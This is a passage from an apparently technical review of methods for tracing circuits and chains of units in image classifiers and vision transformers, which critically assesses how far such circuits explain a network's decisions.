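| Basic autoencoder | 77.6% | 19.3 | 10.8 |

The unchanged accuracy is useful because a chain through the new units still describes the original network. But it isn't evidence that the split is right, since the new weights add up to the old ones and even a random split would give the same output. Only the other two columns give evidence about whether the units have clearer meanings, and they come from automatic measures.

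An experiment with a captioning model gives more direct evidence. In one example, Bağcı and colleagues asked the model whether a picture contained a cake, found the DUNE units that contributed most to the answer "yes", and suppressed them. The model then left the cake out of its caption. When the methods removed the chosen object equally often, suppressing DUNE units kept more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing original units or autoencoder features did. This suggests that the split did not divide the original units arbitrarily.

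DUNE currently works for fully connected layers and 1 by 1 filters, which covers many of the filters in ResNet-50 but none of the 3 by 3 filters in VGG-16. It also splits each unit separately, so several of the new units may stand for the same thing.

Both methods have a further limit when used to trace chains. To keep the output exact, they add the new filters back together before the next layer, so that layer receives the same mixed signal as before. In the example, fur and walls would have separately named routes into the filter but share one route out, with the same weights for dogs and mazes. Whether a later filter responds to the signal as a dog or a maze still depends on which other filters the picture activates.

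## Chains of units other than single filters

A researcher can test a single filter by switching it off, but a chain of single filters can be hard to interpret. Polysemantic filters respond to several different things, so one label doesn't describe them. Filters in the same layer also often respond to much the same thing, so the chain may show several similar nodes for one feature, and removing any one of them changes little. Some researchers therefore link groups of filters, directions in a layer's activity, whole components of the network, or artificial units that a second network learns. These units solve some of the problems of single filters, but most depend more on the researcher's choices.

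### Groups of filters

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) builds a class-level chain from the class score down. The method cuts pictures of the class into about 2,500 overlapping patches of three sizes and lists the 50 patches that activate each filter most. It then looks for filters in the previous layer whose removal changes that list. The overlap is the fraction of the original 50 patches still on the list after the removal, so if 10 remain, the overlap is 0.2. The "core" filters are the ones whose joint removal leaves the smallest overlap, and the method usually keeps up to 16 of them.

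A layer of 512 filters has about 10³⁰ sets of 16, so testing them all is impossible. Cao and colleagues score each filter with Integrated Gradients and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores. The chain can therefore include inhibitory filters, which many other methods leave out. But the overlap can miss an input's contribution. If removing an input halves a filter's response to every patch, the patches keep the same order and the overlap is still 1.

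The method clusters each filter's 50 patches by the activations they produce, which separates a polysemantic filter's meanings. It then groups filters that share a meaning. If filter A responds to petals and clocks, B to petals and C to clocks, then A and B form a petal group, and A and C form a clock group. The link between two groups is the sum of the scores between their members, with each score calculated on the patches for the relevant meaning.

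Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. For single filters, the correlation between the score and the actual change in the list was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, though it fell as they removed more filters at once. Switching off the core filters in one late GoogLeNet layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of random filters had little effect. Keeping only the core filters preserved far more accuracy than keeping random ones. The results were unstable with four or eight core filters for each later filter, but with 20 or more the loss was negligible.

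Choosing filters by weight came closer to matching the core filters than choosing them at random did. Across a single convolutional layer in ResNet-50, removing the core filters displaced about four more of the 50 patches than removing the 16 filters with the largest weights. In GoogLeNet, it displaced less than one more. The Circuits team studied GoogLeNet, so their reliance on large weights may have had little effect on their results from one layer to the next.

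The accuracy tests keep or remove all the core filters in a layer together, so they would give the same result without any grouping. An example with bees does test the groups. In a late layer of ResNet-50, Cao and colleagues found groups for pink petals, a green background and the bee. Most of the pictures the network misclassified as "bee" activated the petal and background groups strongly. Switching off the filters in these groups changed the answer, while switching off random filters barely affected it. This shows that the groups matter to the decision, but it doesn't establish Cao and colleagues' assumption that the network treats each group as a unit.

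### Directions in a layer's activity

A direction gives every filter in the layer a weight, whereas a group only includes or excludes each one, so a direction can describe a feature spread unevenly over many filters. CHAIN, described earlier, needed labelled pictures to find its directions. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) find concepts without labels, one class at a time.

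The method starts with 50 pictures of the class. It divides each picture into regions with similar activations in the highest layer being studied, then divides each region again using the activations one layer down, and so on to the lowest layer. It then cuts out each region, blanks everything around it, enlarges it and runs the network on the result. Regions with similar average activations in a layer form a cluster, and each cluster is a concept. The blanking keeps the truck around a wheel from affecting the wheel's activations, but it also means the network runs on pictures unlike any photograph.

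To link two concepts, Kowal and colleagues train a simple classifier on the earlier layer's activations to tell the earlier concept's regions from random pictures. The classifier's weights give the concept's direction. For each region of the later concept, they use the gradient to work out whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept's cluster. The strength of the link is

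regions where the step helps / all regions of the later concept.

If the step helps in 40 of 50 regions, the strength is 0.8. A concept with no consistent effect scores about 0.5, and a statistical test against random pictures removes links that could be due to chance. The measure counts how often a concept helps but not how much, so a concept that helps very slightly in every region scores 1, while one that helps a great deal in 80% of regions scores 0.8.

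In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", the units for wheels and asphalt in one layer lead to a unit for "wheel on the road" in the next. These links are computed from gradients, so they reflect more than how often the linked units appear together.

Across 50 classes, the average number of concepts per class in ResNet-50 fell from 10.4 in the first of its four stages to 3.0 in the last, while the average strength of the links rose from 0.41 to 0.92. The other networks ended with about two concepts, typically one for the object and one for its surroundings. The method may cause part of this decline, because it divides the pictures further at each lower layer and so has more regions to cluster there.

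Kowal and colleagues also compared three convolutional networks with two vision transformers. In the final layer, link strengths varied more in the transformers, which they suggest may help explain why transformers classify better. Training can also make a large difference, even with the same kind of architecture. When ResNet-50 was trained on captioned images, as in CLIP, the average link strength in its last stage was 0.63 instead of 0.92. A comparison of five networks can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

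The evidence for the concepts is better than the evidence for the links. Pushing a layer's activations away from a concept reduced accuracy faster than pushing them in a random direction. To test the links, Kowal and colleagues averaged the links' strengths along all the routes from a concept to the class. Concepts with higher averages tended to produce higher class scores when the network was given only their regions. But the strength of the last link in each route directly measures the effect on the class score, which could account for much of the correlation.

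### When there is no natural next layer

A vision transformer needs different units because it divides the picture into patches, for example 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, instead of sliding filters across it. It turns each patch into a list of numbers. Many versions add another list, the classification token, which gathers information for the final answer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between patches, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each patch separately.

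Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

A component in layer 10 reads this total, so it can use what layer 2 added even if the layers in between did not use it. ResNet-50's shortcuts work similarly, except that a ReLU follows each addition. In a 12-layer transformer, 66 pairs of layers can be directly linked, and only 11 of those pairs are adjacent.

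According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a feature that stays in the residual stream shows up again at every layer. A chain that links only neighbouring layers can therefore look more complicated than the computation it describes. For example, a wheel feature that layer 2 writes and layer 10 reads would take up nine nodes in such a chain, though only layer 2 computed it.

### One neuron in each layer

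Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, nevertheless look for a path with exactly one MLP neuron in each layer. When they ranked neurons one at a time, two transformers with nearly the same structure had their most important neurons at opposite ends of the network. They argue that such a ranking misses how information travels between layers, so they score all the neurons on a path together.

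The method raises the chosen neurons from zero to their actual activations in 20 steps and records the gradients of the right answer's probability. The score is

(sum of the activations) × (average sum of the gradients).

The search picks the best neuron in the first layer, then the second-layer neuron that gives the highest score when combined with it, and so on. It doesn't revise earlier choices, so the path it finds may not be the best overall.

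This joint score multiplies the sum of the neurons' activations by the sum of their average gradients, whereas the usual Integrated Gradients total multiplies each neuron's activation only by its own gradient. If two neurons have activations of 1 and 3 and average gradients of 0.2 and 0.1, the joint score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, while the usual total is 0.5. In one of the networks, the average score was 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1, so the score can rank paths but doesn't measure how much of the probability a path accounts for.

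Removing the neurons is a more direct test. The table shows the change in accuracy after setting one neuron per layer to zero. "Influence Pattern" is an older method that also uses averaged gradients.

| Network | Most active neurons | Influence Pattern | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% |
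| MAE-B-16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% |

These effects are large for only 12 neurons, one per layer in the base-size networks. They are especially large in MAE-B-16, which was first trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Doubling the same neurons raised accuracy by 2% to 7%, but this is less impressive because the search used the correct label to choose neurons that favour it.

Neither experiment tests whether the neurons form a path. Each neuron can write to the stream and affect the answer without influencing the next neuron on the list. Wang and colleagues do show that one neuron per layer can matter a lot and that similar classes tend to use similar neurons.

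### Circuits made of connections

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) instead test each connection between components and leave the components whole. Their method, Vi-CD, treats every attention head and MLP as a node, with an edge to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. To limit the number of edges, all the heads in a layer share one receiving node. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads then has about 2,000 edges.

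The method needs two versions of each picture. In the corrupted version, a program cuts out the object, such as a zebra, and an image generator fills the hole with plausible background. Żukowska and colleagues run the network on both versions and save what every component adds to the stream. They then go through the edges one at a time:

1. Replace what the sender passes along this edge with its value from the corrupted picture, leaving its other edges alone.
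2. Measure how much the score for the class changes.
3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the corrupted value in place and drop the edge from the circuit. Otherwise, restore the original value.

At the end, only the edges in the circuit carry information from the original picture. Unlike zeros or averages, the replacement values come from a realistic picture, though their combination with the original values may still be unusual.

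Suppose a component receives 3 from head A and 2 from head B on the original picture, and 0.5 from A and 2 from B on the corrupted one. Patching A's edge lowers the total from 5 to 2.5. Patching B's edge leaves it at 5, so the circuit excludes B, even if B detects grassland and the network relies on it. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want circuits for the object. A zebra circuit without background detectors therefore isn't evidence that the network ignores the background.

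In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the circuits gave nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 by the count above. They were roughly ten times smaller than comparably accurate circuits from the best competing method, which estimates each edge's effect from averaged gradients. Vi-CD is slower, however, because it has to patch every edge at least once.

The accuracy covers only pictures of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to everything would score 100% for zebras. Yu and colleagues used a harder test for their class-level chains in VGG-16, also counting how many pictures of other classes the chains wrongly accepted. Żukowska and colleagues partly address the problem by merging the circuits for two classes into a network that could tell the two apart.

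Circuits for the same class also varied with the sample of pictures. Their overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges each share 150 edges. Żukowska and colleagues think this variation suggests that the network has several ways to do the same job. That is plausible, but removing edges one after another against a fixed threshold could also produce different circuits when two edges can replace each other.

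They also traced circuits for the misleading written labels that fool CLIP, the weakness that Rajaram and colleagues had targeted. They found the direction in which the text shifted the circuit's activations and subtracted it, rather than cutting edges as before. With large text on the pictures, the share that CLIP classified as the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran around the border, the method blocked the attack almost as well, but clean accuracy fell from 57.1% to 49.9%. Treating random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect, which is good evidence that the edges Vi-CD found carry information about the text.

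A Vi-CD circuit shows which components pass information to each other, but not what that information represents. One MLP contains thousands of neurons, so an edge from it could carry information about stripes, legs or both.

### What a transcoder does

A transcoder is a second network that replaces an MLP to make its content easier to interpret. It is trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a large set of units of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and name them by looking at pictures, as they do with filters. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder copies a step of the computation, so its weights connect the MLP's input to its output.

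An ordinary transcoder handles one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, which, according to *CLT-Forge* (2026), Anthropic introduced for language models, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs:

active features in layer i = threshold(encoder weights × stream at layer i)

copied output of layer j = sum over all layers i up to j of (decoder weights from i to j × active features in layer i)

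The threshold sets weak responses to zero. One wheel feature in layer 2 can supply what several later MLPs add about wheels, so the chain doesn't need a copy of the feature in every layer. A related tool, the crosscoder, learns a single set of features from the activations of several layers at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how this removes duplicates and lets a chain skip layers that only pass a feature along.

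Cross-layer transcoders never reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs perfectly. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on two of CLIP's vision transformers. The transcoders reproduced between 85% and 95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, averaged over layers. In one test, the figure was at least 96% in the first and last layers but only about 86% in some of the later middle layers.

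A chain built on the transcoder can't include anything in the missing 5% to 15%, and a small numerical error can remove a whole link. Suppose an MLP writes 10 to the stream and the transcoder writes 9. If a later feature computes ReLU(x − 9.5), it fires at 0.5 in the original network and not at all with the transcoder. Errors also accumulate when one transcoder's output feeds the next. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they replaced the later MLPs, or all of them for the classification token alone. A researcher can instead add the missing part back as a fixed correction for each picture. This restores the original answer, but the correction then becomes an unexplainable input to the chain.

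A cross-layer transcoder might reproduce the network's outputs perfectly but compute them differently. If layer 2 computes something that layers 5 and 7 refine, the transcoder can learn to predict the refined result directly from layer 2. The chain would then contain one long link in place of the network's three steps.

With this caution, the transcoders give some idea of which layers contribute to which. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that each layer's features mostly explained that layer's own output for the picture patches, while contributions for the classification token came from many earlier layers. Four of the 12 layers, chosen by their contribution to the final output, were enough to recover the original accuracy.

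### Concept circuits from weights and activity

Because a transcoder's weights are fixed after training, it may be possible to read links from them, as the Circuits team did with filters. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried this with CLIP, DINO (which learned from pictures alone) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t, they add up everything s writes to the layers in between and measure how well the sum matches the pattern t responds to.

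The weights alone were misleading. All the features share one stream, so two of them can have a large weight between them by accident and almost never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often the two features fire together. A weight of 2 between features that fire together in 1% of cases scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 between features that fire together in 20% of cases scores 0.1. The title is a little too strong, because the final links depend on activity as well as weights.

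The combination was tested on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the ten highest-ranked features for each class with their average values and measuring accuracy. The test was repeated with features ranked by only one of the two quantities.

| Network | Intact | Weight × firing together | Weight only | Firing together only | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
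| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The product identified more important features than either quantity alone in all three networks. The advantage was large for CLIP and modest for DINO. This test, like many of the earlier removal tests, checks the features but not the links between them.

For a single picture, Chen and colleagues use activation times gradient instead. In a photograph of a school bus, the chain led from colours and a grid texture to wheels and windows, and then to "school bus". They also built chains from sparse autoencoders with the same number of features as the transcoder. When they kept only the features in the chain, the transcoder preserved more of the original behaviour than the sparse autoencoders did, by an average of 24.4% for CLIP.

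These chains helped correct a known fault on the Waterbirds test set, where a classifier learns to use the background as a clue and does badly on waterbirds photographed on land. Chen and colleagues traced one chain from pictures with water and another from pictures with land, kept the features that appeared in both, and neutralised the rest. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% on landbirds on land. Neutralising the same number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%.

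Their search for misleading clues is less convincing. They look for features that have a large weight into a class's main feature but rarely fire with it, and report graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Both match earlier findings. But they also describe accidental interference as a large weight between features that rarely fire together, so it would take a separate experiment to show that the network uses a clue found this way.

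Transcoders replace only the MLPs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits capture attention only indirectly. An attention head may determine which patch's wheel feature reaches the classification token, and the chain wouldn't show why.

### Features shared by two networks

Chains traced separately in two networks are hard to compare because each network has its own features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addressed this by training a single autoencoder on the activations of several networks, which gave the networks a common list of features. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extend the idea from features to chains with Universal Circuits, which use a single cross-layer transcoder for two vision models.

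For each class, the method traces a circuit in both models and keeps the features that appear in both. A few hundred shared features were typically enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in each model. The baseline is the full circuit, not the original network, so if a full circuit classified 80% of pictures correctly, 89% of that would be about 71%.

Hundreds of other features are in the common list but in only one model's circuit, so two models can represent the same thing and rely on it to different degrees. Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without training the second any further. The transfer is stronger evidence of a shared computation than the overlap between the circuits, because a transcoder trained to describe two models with one list of features will tend to find features that suit both.

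## How far a chain explains the network's decision

A diagram of a chain often comes with a claim like "this is how the network recognised the crocodile". The tracing alone doesn't establish that. Getting from the diagram to the claim takes six premises:

1. The names on the filters are right.
2. The links are causal, so that changing an earlier filter changes the later one.
3. What the diagram leaves out doesn't matter to the decision.
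4. Similar pictures would give the same chain.
5. The chain is specific to the class and wouldn't give the same answer for other things.
6. The diagram shows how the network combines the parts.

Filter names are often incomplete, especially for polysemantic filters, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that someone can alter a network so that the pictures people use to name its units are misleading. Causal links have better support, because researchers have confirmed many of them by switching filters off. But a chain with correct names and causal links can still misdescribe a decision, so the other four premises need separate tests.

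### What the diagram leaves out

The hand-drawn diagram of InceptionV1's car detector has four filters, and the bee eater graph for VGG-16 has at most seven. Circuits that can classify pictures by themselves are far bigger. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. They selected each circuit from the 3,840 output channels of the network's four main stages and set the rest to zero. Their most accurate circuits kept 34% of these channels on average, or roughly 1,300 per class.

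Even that figure makes the circuits look better than they are, because the filters inside each stage stayed on. Other methods count different things. Żukowska and colleagues' circuits for a vision transformer had only about 200 connections, but a single connection can carry the output of thousands of neurons.

One defense of small diagrams is that they only need to show the main causes, just as someone can blame a fire on a dropped match without mentioning the oxygen. Some evidence supports this view. When Kwon and colleagues loosened their threshold for links, which lets more filters into the chains, removing the chains usually lowered the class score by about as much as before. They suggest that only a small part of the network is active for a given picture and the rest is redundant. Achtibat and colleagues also found that switching off the 14 most relevant of 512 filters removed most of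 VGG-16's confidence.

Those experiments show that a few filters can be necessary, but not that they are enough. The comparison with oxygen fails if the missing filters were pushing towards a different answer. In Anani and colleagues' test, the full ResNet-101 was right on 78% of the pictures, and the circuits were right on 95% of the same pictures. So on at least 17 pictures in every 100, the circuits gave a different answer from the network and therefore can't explain how it decided.

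An explanation of the network should be compared with the network's own answers, including its mistakes. Higher accuracy would be welcome if the aim were to build a better classifier, but a crocodile circuit that corrects the network's errors has left out whatever caused them, which a researcher debugging the network would want to find.

### Letting random subsets of pictures vote

Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for one class can vary with the sample of pictures. If a few different photographs of crocodiles can change the chain, it is hard to say which version explains how the network recognizes crocodiles. Anani and colleagues try to keep only the parts that would stay the same if the photographs changed.

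Their method works with almost any way of tracing a circuit. In the main experiments, the underlying method ranks the channels in each stage by relevance and keeps a fixed share from the top. The procedure for one class goes like this:

1. Start with 50 pictures of the class.
2. Delete each picture with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
3. Trace a circuit from the remaining pictures and record which channels it contains.
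4. Do this 1,000 times with fresh deletions, and count the votes for each channel.
5. Keep a channel if it is reliably in more than 95% of the circuits, and rule it out if it is reliably missing from more than 95%. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the channel out of the final circuit.

The votes give a guarantee about sets of pictures that nobody has tried. The number of changes that it covers, called the radius, is

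r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋,

where p is the probability of deletion, τ is the voting threshold, and the brackets mean rounding down. The default settings give log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the radius is 1. The guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one picture.

If someone replaces one of the 50 pictures, the replacement makes no difference in the 60% of random subsets from which the procedure deletes that picture. Only the other 40% of the votes can change, so a channel with 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, the procedure would delete both pictures from only 36% of the subsets. The other 64% of the votes could change, and the channel could fall to 31%.

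Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays the same after such a change, but this argument proves something slightly weaker. A channel with 55% of the votes still has a majority, but it would not pass the 95% threshold if someone ran the whole procedure again. The channels on which the method abstained have no guarantee, so one of them could enter the new circuit.

One picture in 50 is also a small change. A larger radius requires deleting more pictures. A radius of 59 needs p = 0.99, which leaves an average of half a picture out of 50, and accuracy dropped sharply at that setting. With 1,000 pictures per class, however, circuits with a radius of 59 were more accurate than uncertified ones, so the radius is small mostly because there were few pictures.

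To test stability directly, Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times for each class with different random deletions, and the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. This mainly shows that 1,000 votes are enough, since every run started from the same 50 pictures. A more useful test was to trace circuits again from other collections of pictures, such as ones of objects in unusual surroundings. Certified circuits generally changed less than uncertified ones, though both changed a lot on one collection.

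### What a stable circuit can miss

The improvement in accuracy depends heavily on how the underlying method ranks channels. The table gives the results for ResNet-101 on ImageNet, where the full network scores 0.78. "Rank" means the method scores a channel by its position in each picture's ranking.

| Channels ranked by | Uncertified: accuracy | Uncertified: channels kept | Certified: accuracy | Certified: channels kept |
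|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.83 | 70% | 0.95 | 34% |
| Activation | 0.80 | 70% | 0.82 | 50% |
| Rank | 0.81 | 70% | 0.82 | 59% |

Only relevance gives a large gain. On a vision transformer, certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. These results are also the best from a range of circuit sizes, and for ImageNet, Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on the same pictures they had used to trace them. Simple averaging explains only part of the improvement. Keeping every channel that won more than half of the votes did better than tracing a single circuit but clearly worse than the 95% rule.

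Anani and colleagues think that abstaining removes misleading clues. For "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the dropped channels responded to hands and wrists. The smaller circuit was also more accurate.

That is a good reason to prefer it for detecting watches, but not for explaining the network. If ResNet-101 uses the wrist in a picture to recognize a watch, an explanation of that decision should include the wrist. A channel can be unstable simply because it matters for only some of the pictures, like the one for the swimming pool in the pictures of houses. A misleading clue can also be stable. Most training pictures of tench show someone's hands, so channels for hands might win nearly every vote on pictures like those.

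Voting also works badly for interchangeable filters. Suppose either filter P or filter Q is enough for the network to recognize the class, and a tracing method picks P on half the subsets and Q on the other half. Each gets 50% of the votes, so the 95% rule leaves out both, even though the network needs one of them.

### Agreement on every nearby picture

A circuit can also stop matching the network when a single picture changes slightly. Hadad and colleagues tested this with the verification software they had used to compare zeros and averages. They joined a network to a copy of its circuit so that both received the same picture. The software checked whether the two sets of class scores stayed within a fixed distance of each other for every picture in a small continuous range around the original, rather than for a sample of those pictures.

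The experiments compared an ordinary search, which checked agreement only on example pictures, with one that ran the verification at each step. The units were neurons in the experiments on handwritten digits and filters in those on other pictures.

| Pictures | Ordinary search: units kept | Ordinary search: circuits that passed | Verified search: units kept | Verified search: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
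| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits passed, and on average they had only one to three more units than the circuits from ordinary searches. The ordinary searches took less than a second each, but most of their circuits failed.

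This standard may be too strict. A circuit fails if even one picture in the range breaks the agreement, and that picture may be a pattern of faint noise that no camera would produce. A circuit that fails may therefore still be useful on photographs. But the test has an advantage over Anani and colleagues' accuracy figures, because it compares the circuit with the network instead of with the correct label, so a circuit can't pass by correcting the network's mistakes.

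The main limitation of verification is network size. It works for small networks, but these results don't show that it would be practical for ResNet-101. Verification also doesn't show whether the search would find a different circuit with a different set of pictures, which is the problem that voting addresses.

### More than one circuit can work

Even perfect agreement doesn't make a circuit unique. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six parts with XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The whole network outputs x₂. These are the parts that matter here:

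| Part | Its output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ | x₁ |
| v₄ | x₁ XOR x₂ |

Keeping only v₁ gives x₂ for every input. So does keeping only v₂ and v₄, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. The two circuits share no parts and suggest different explanations. The first suggests that the network reads x₂ directly, while the second suggests that it computes x₂ from x₁ and whether the two inputs differ.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks, not just those computing XOR, several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation, so agreeing on which units form the circuit wouldn't settle what they compute.

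*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that a language model can have several circuits with little overlap that each do the same task. This is possible because the output is roughly a sum of many contributions, and different subsets can have nearly the same sum. Suppose a class score is 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36, and the class wins whenever its score is at least 18. The contributions 8, 7 and 3 add up to 18, and so do 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1, so either group is enough on its own. With thousands of connections, there are an enormous number of such groups.

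Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives of this kind in three small language models. One question was about the villain in the story whose hero is the main character of The Lion King. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question about the main character made the models rank "Simba" above "Scar". A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Four neurons were enough to cause this change in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

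Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, either of two subsets with no shared neurons could change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had started with a small lead, and in 4 of the 13 where it had started with a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so that pattern needs to be tested on new cases. The method isn't specific to language, and a researcher could run the same 4,096 tests on a chain of a dozen filters.

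This is a considerable problem for a search for the smallest sufficient circuit. The search may return 8, 7 and 3, but all eight contributions were present in the intact network, so calling one group "the" circuit is arbitrary. It is less of a problem for a record of contributions, which would list all eight with their sizes. Such a record becomes arbitrary only when someone keeps the top few and says that the rest didn't matter.

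Żukowska and colleagues suggest treating the result of a search as a distribution over plausible circuits instead of one true circuit. That makes sense if the alternatives come from the network and not from the search. In language models, at least some of the redundancy is in the network itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes backup attention heads that contribute more when researchers remove the heads that normally perform the task.

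### Recognising a class or just naming it

*Certified Circuits* reports that the full ResNet-101 classified 7% of ImageNet-A images correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. Taken at face value, these results mean that removing two thirds of the channels made the classifier far more accurate.

The full network's score is low because of how the test pictures were chosen. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by downloading pictures and discarding those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For example, they started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies and kept 80. ResNet-101 is similar to ResNet-50 and fails on most of the same pictures, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% right.

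The circuits did slightly better than people, which is suspicious. The measure may explain this result, since it has the same weakness as Żukowska and colleagues' accuracy test. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%.

A simple example shows how removing channels can push a circuit in that direction. Suppose three filters detect teeth (T), scales (S) and a frill (F), and the class scores are

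crocodile = 2T + 2S, lizard = S + 3F.

The crocodile circuit keeps T and S and sets F to zero. In the first picture, the crocodile's mouth is half hidden and something in the background looks like a frill.

| Picture | T, S, F | Full network: crocodile / lizard | Crocodile circuit: crocodile / lizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | 0.5, 1, 1 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| Lizard | 0, 1, 1 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 1 |

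The circuit corrects the network's mistake on the crocodile but makes a new one on the lizard. A test on crocodiles alone would show only the correction. The crocodile scores are the same as before, so the circuit is no better at detecting crocodiles and has only lost the evidence for competing classes.

*Certified Circuits* does not test a circuit on pictures of other classes in either its main results or its appendices. The appendices vary the random deletions, the architecture, the ranking method, the radius and the voting rule, but they always report the same kind of accuracy. One of the main results comes close to such a test by accident, because it uses ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues also made. On this set, Anani and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 0.98 for certified circuits and 0.81 for the full network.

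None of the 1,000 classes is correct for these pictures. If accuracy means the same thing here as elsewhere, the circuits named their own class on 98% of pictures that didn't show it, a higher false-alarm rate than the full network's. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary pictures, since Hendrycks and colleagues chose these pictures because ResNet-50 confidently mistook them for a known class. The result is still evidence that the circuits favour their own class, which makes it hard to accept the 94% on ImageNet-A as better recognition.

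The network's decision depends on a comparison between class scores, so a circuit that covers only the evidence for crocodiles can't explain whether crocodile or lizard scored higher. It is still reasonable to study that evidence separately, and perhaps a class circuit is meant to describe only the evidence for its own class, with the evidence for lizards in another circuit.

Testing specificity isn't difficult. Yu and colleagues did it in 2018 by also measuring the share of pictures from other classes that their chains accepted. That share matters more as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 equally common classes, a chain that accepted 95% of its own class's pictures and 1% of the rest would accept about ten wrong pictures for every right one. Rajaram and colleagues tested specificity by removing chains from a network on CatFish, and found that each removal harmed only the classes that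 contained the chain's concept.

### What related classes share

A chain can also represent a broader category than its label names. Żukowska and colleagues found that the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuits for revolvers or tench. The revolver circuit was most like those for rifles. The network probably does reuse connections across similar classes, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes growing evidence that language models reuse components across tasks. Much of a diagram labelled "Pembroke corgi" may therefore apply to dogs in general.

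An experiment on a model that matches pictures with captions supports the same conclusion. Żukowska and colleagues used a benchmark whose captions contain words for dangerous things, inserted to mislead the model. They suppressed the circuit for one kind of weapon at a time. The tampering's success rate, as measured by the benchmark, fell from 11.7% to 5.2% with the assault rifle circuit suppressed, 5.7% with the revolver circuit and 4.9% with the rifle circuit. The circuits clearly carry something relevant to weapons, but suppressing any one of the three had a similar effect.

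Removing some units does harm even though they aren't specific to anything. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a language model to choose the capital of a country from two options, and picked 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they were supplying something like a constant that the model needs.

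Hohman and colleagues found some filters that are active on nearly every picture. Switching one off might greatly lower the score for "tench" even if the filter has nothing to do with fish. Replacing its activation with the one from a picture of something else would reveal this, and is a better control than switching off random filters.

### Evidence from what isn't there

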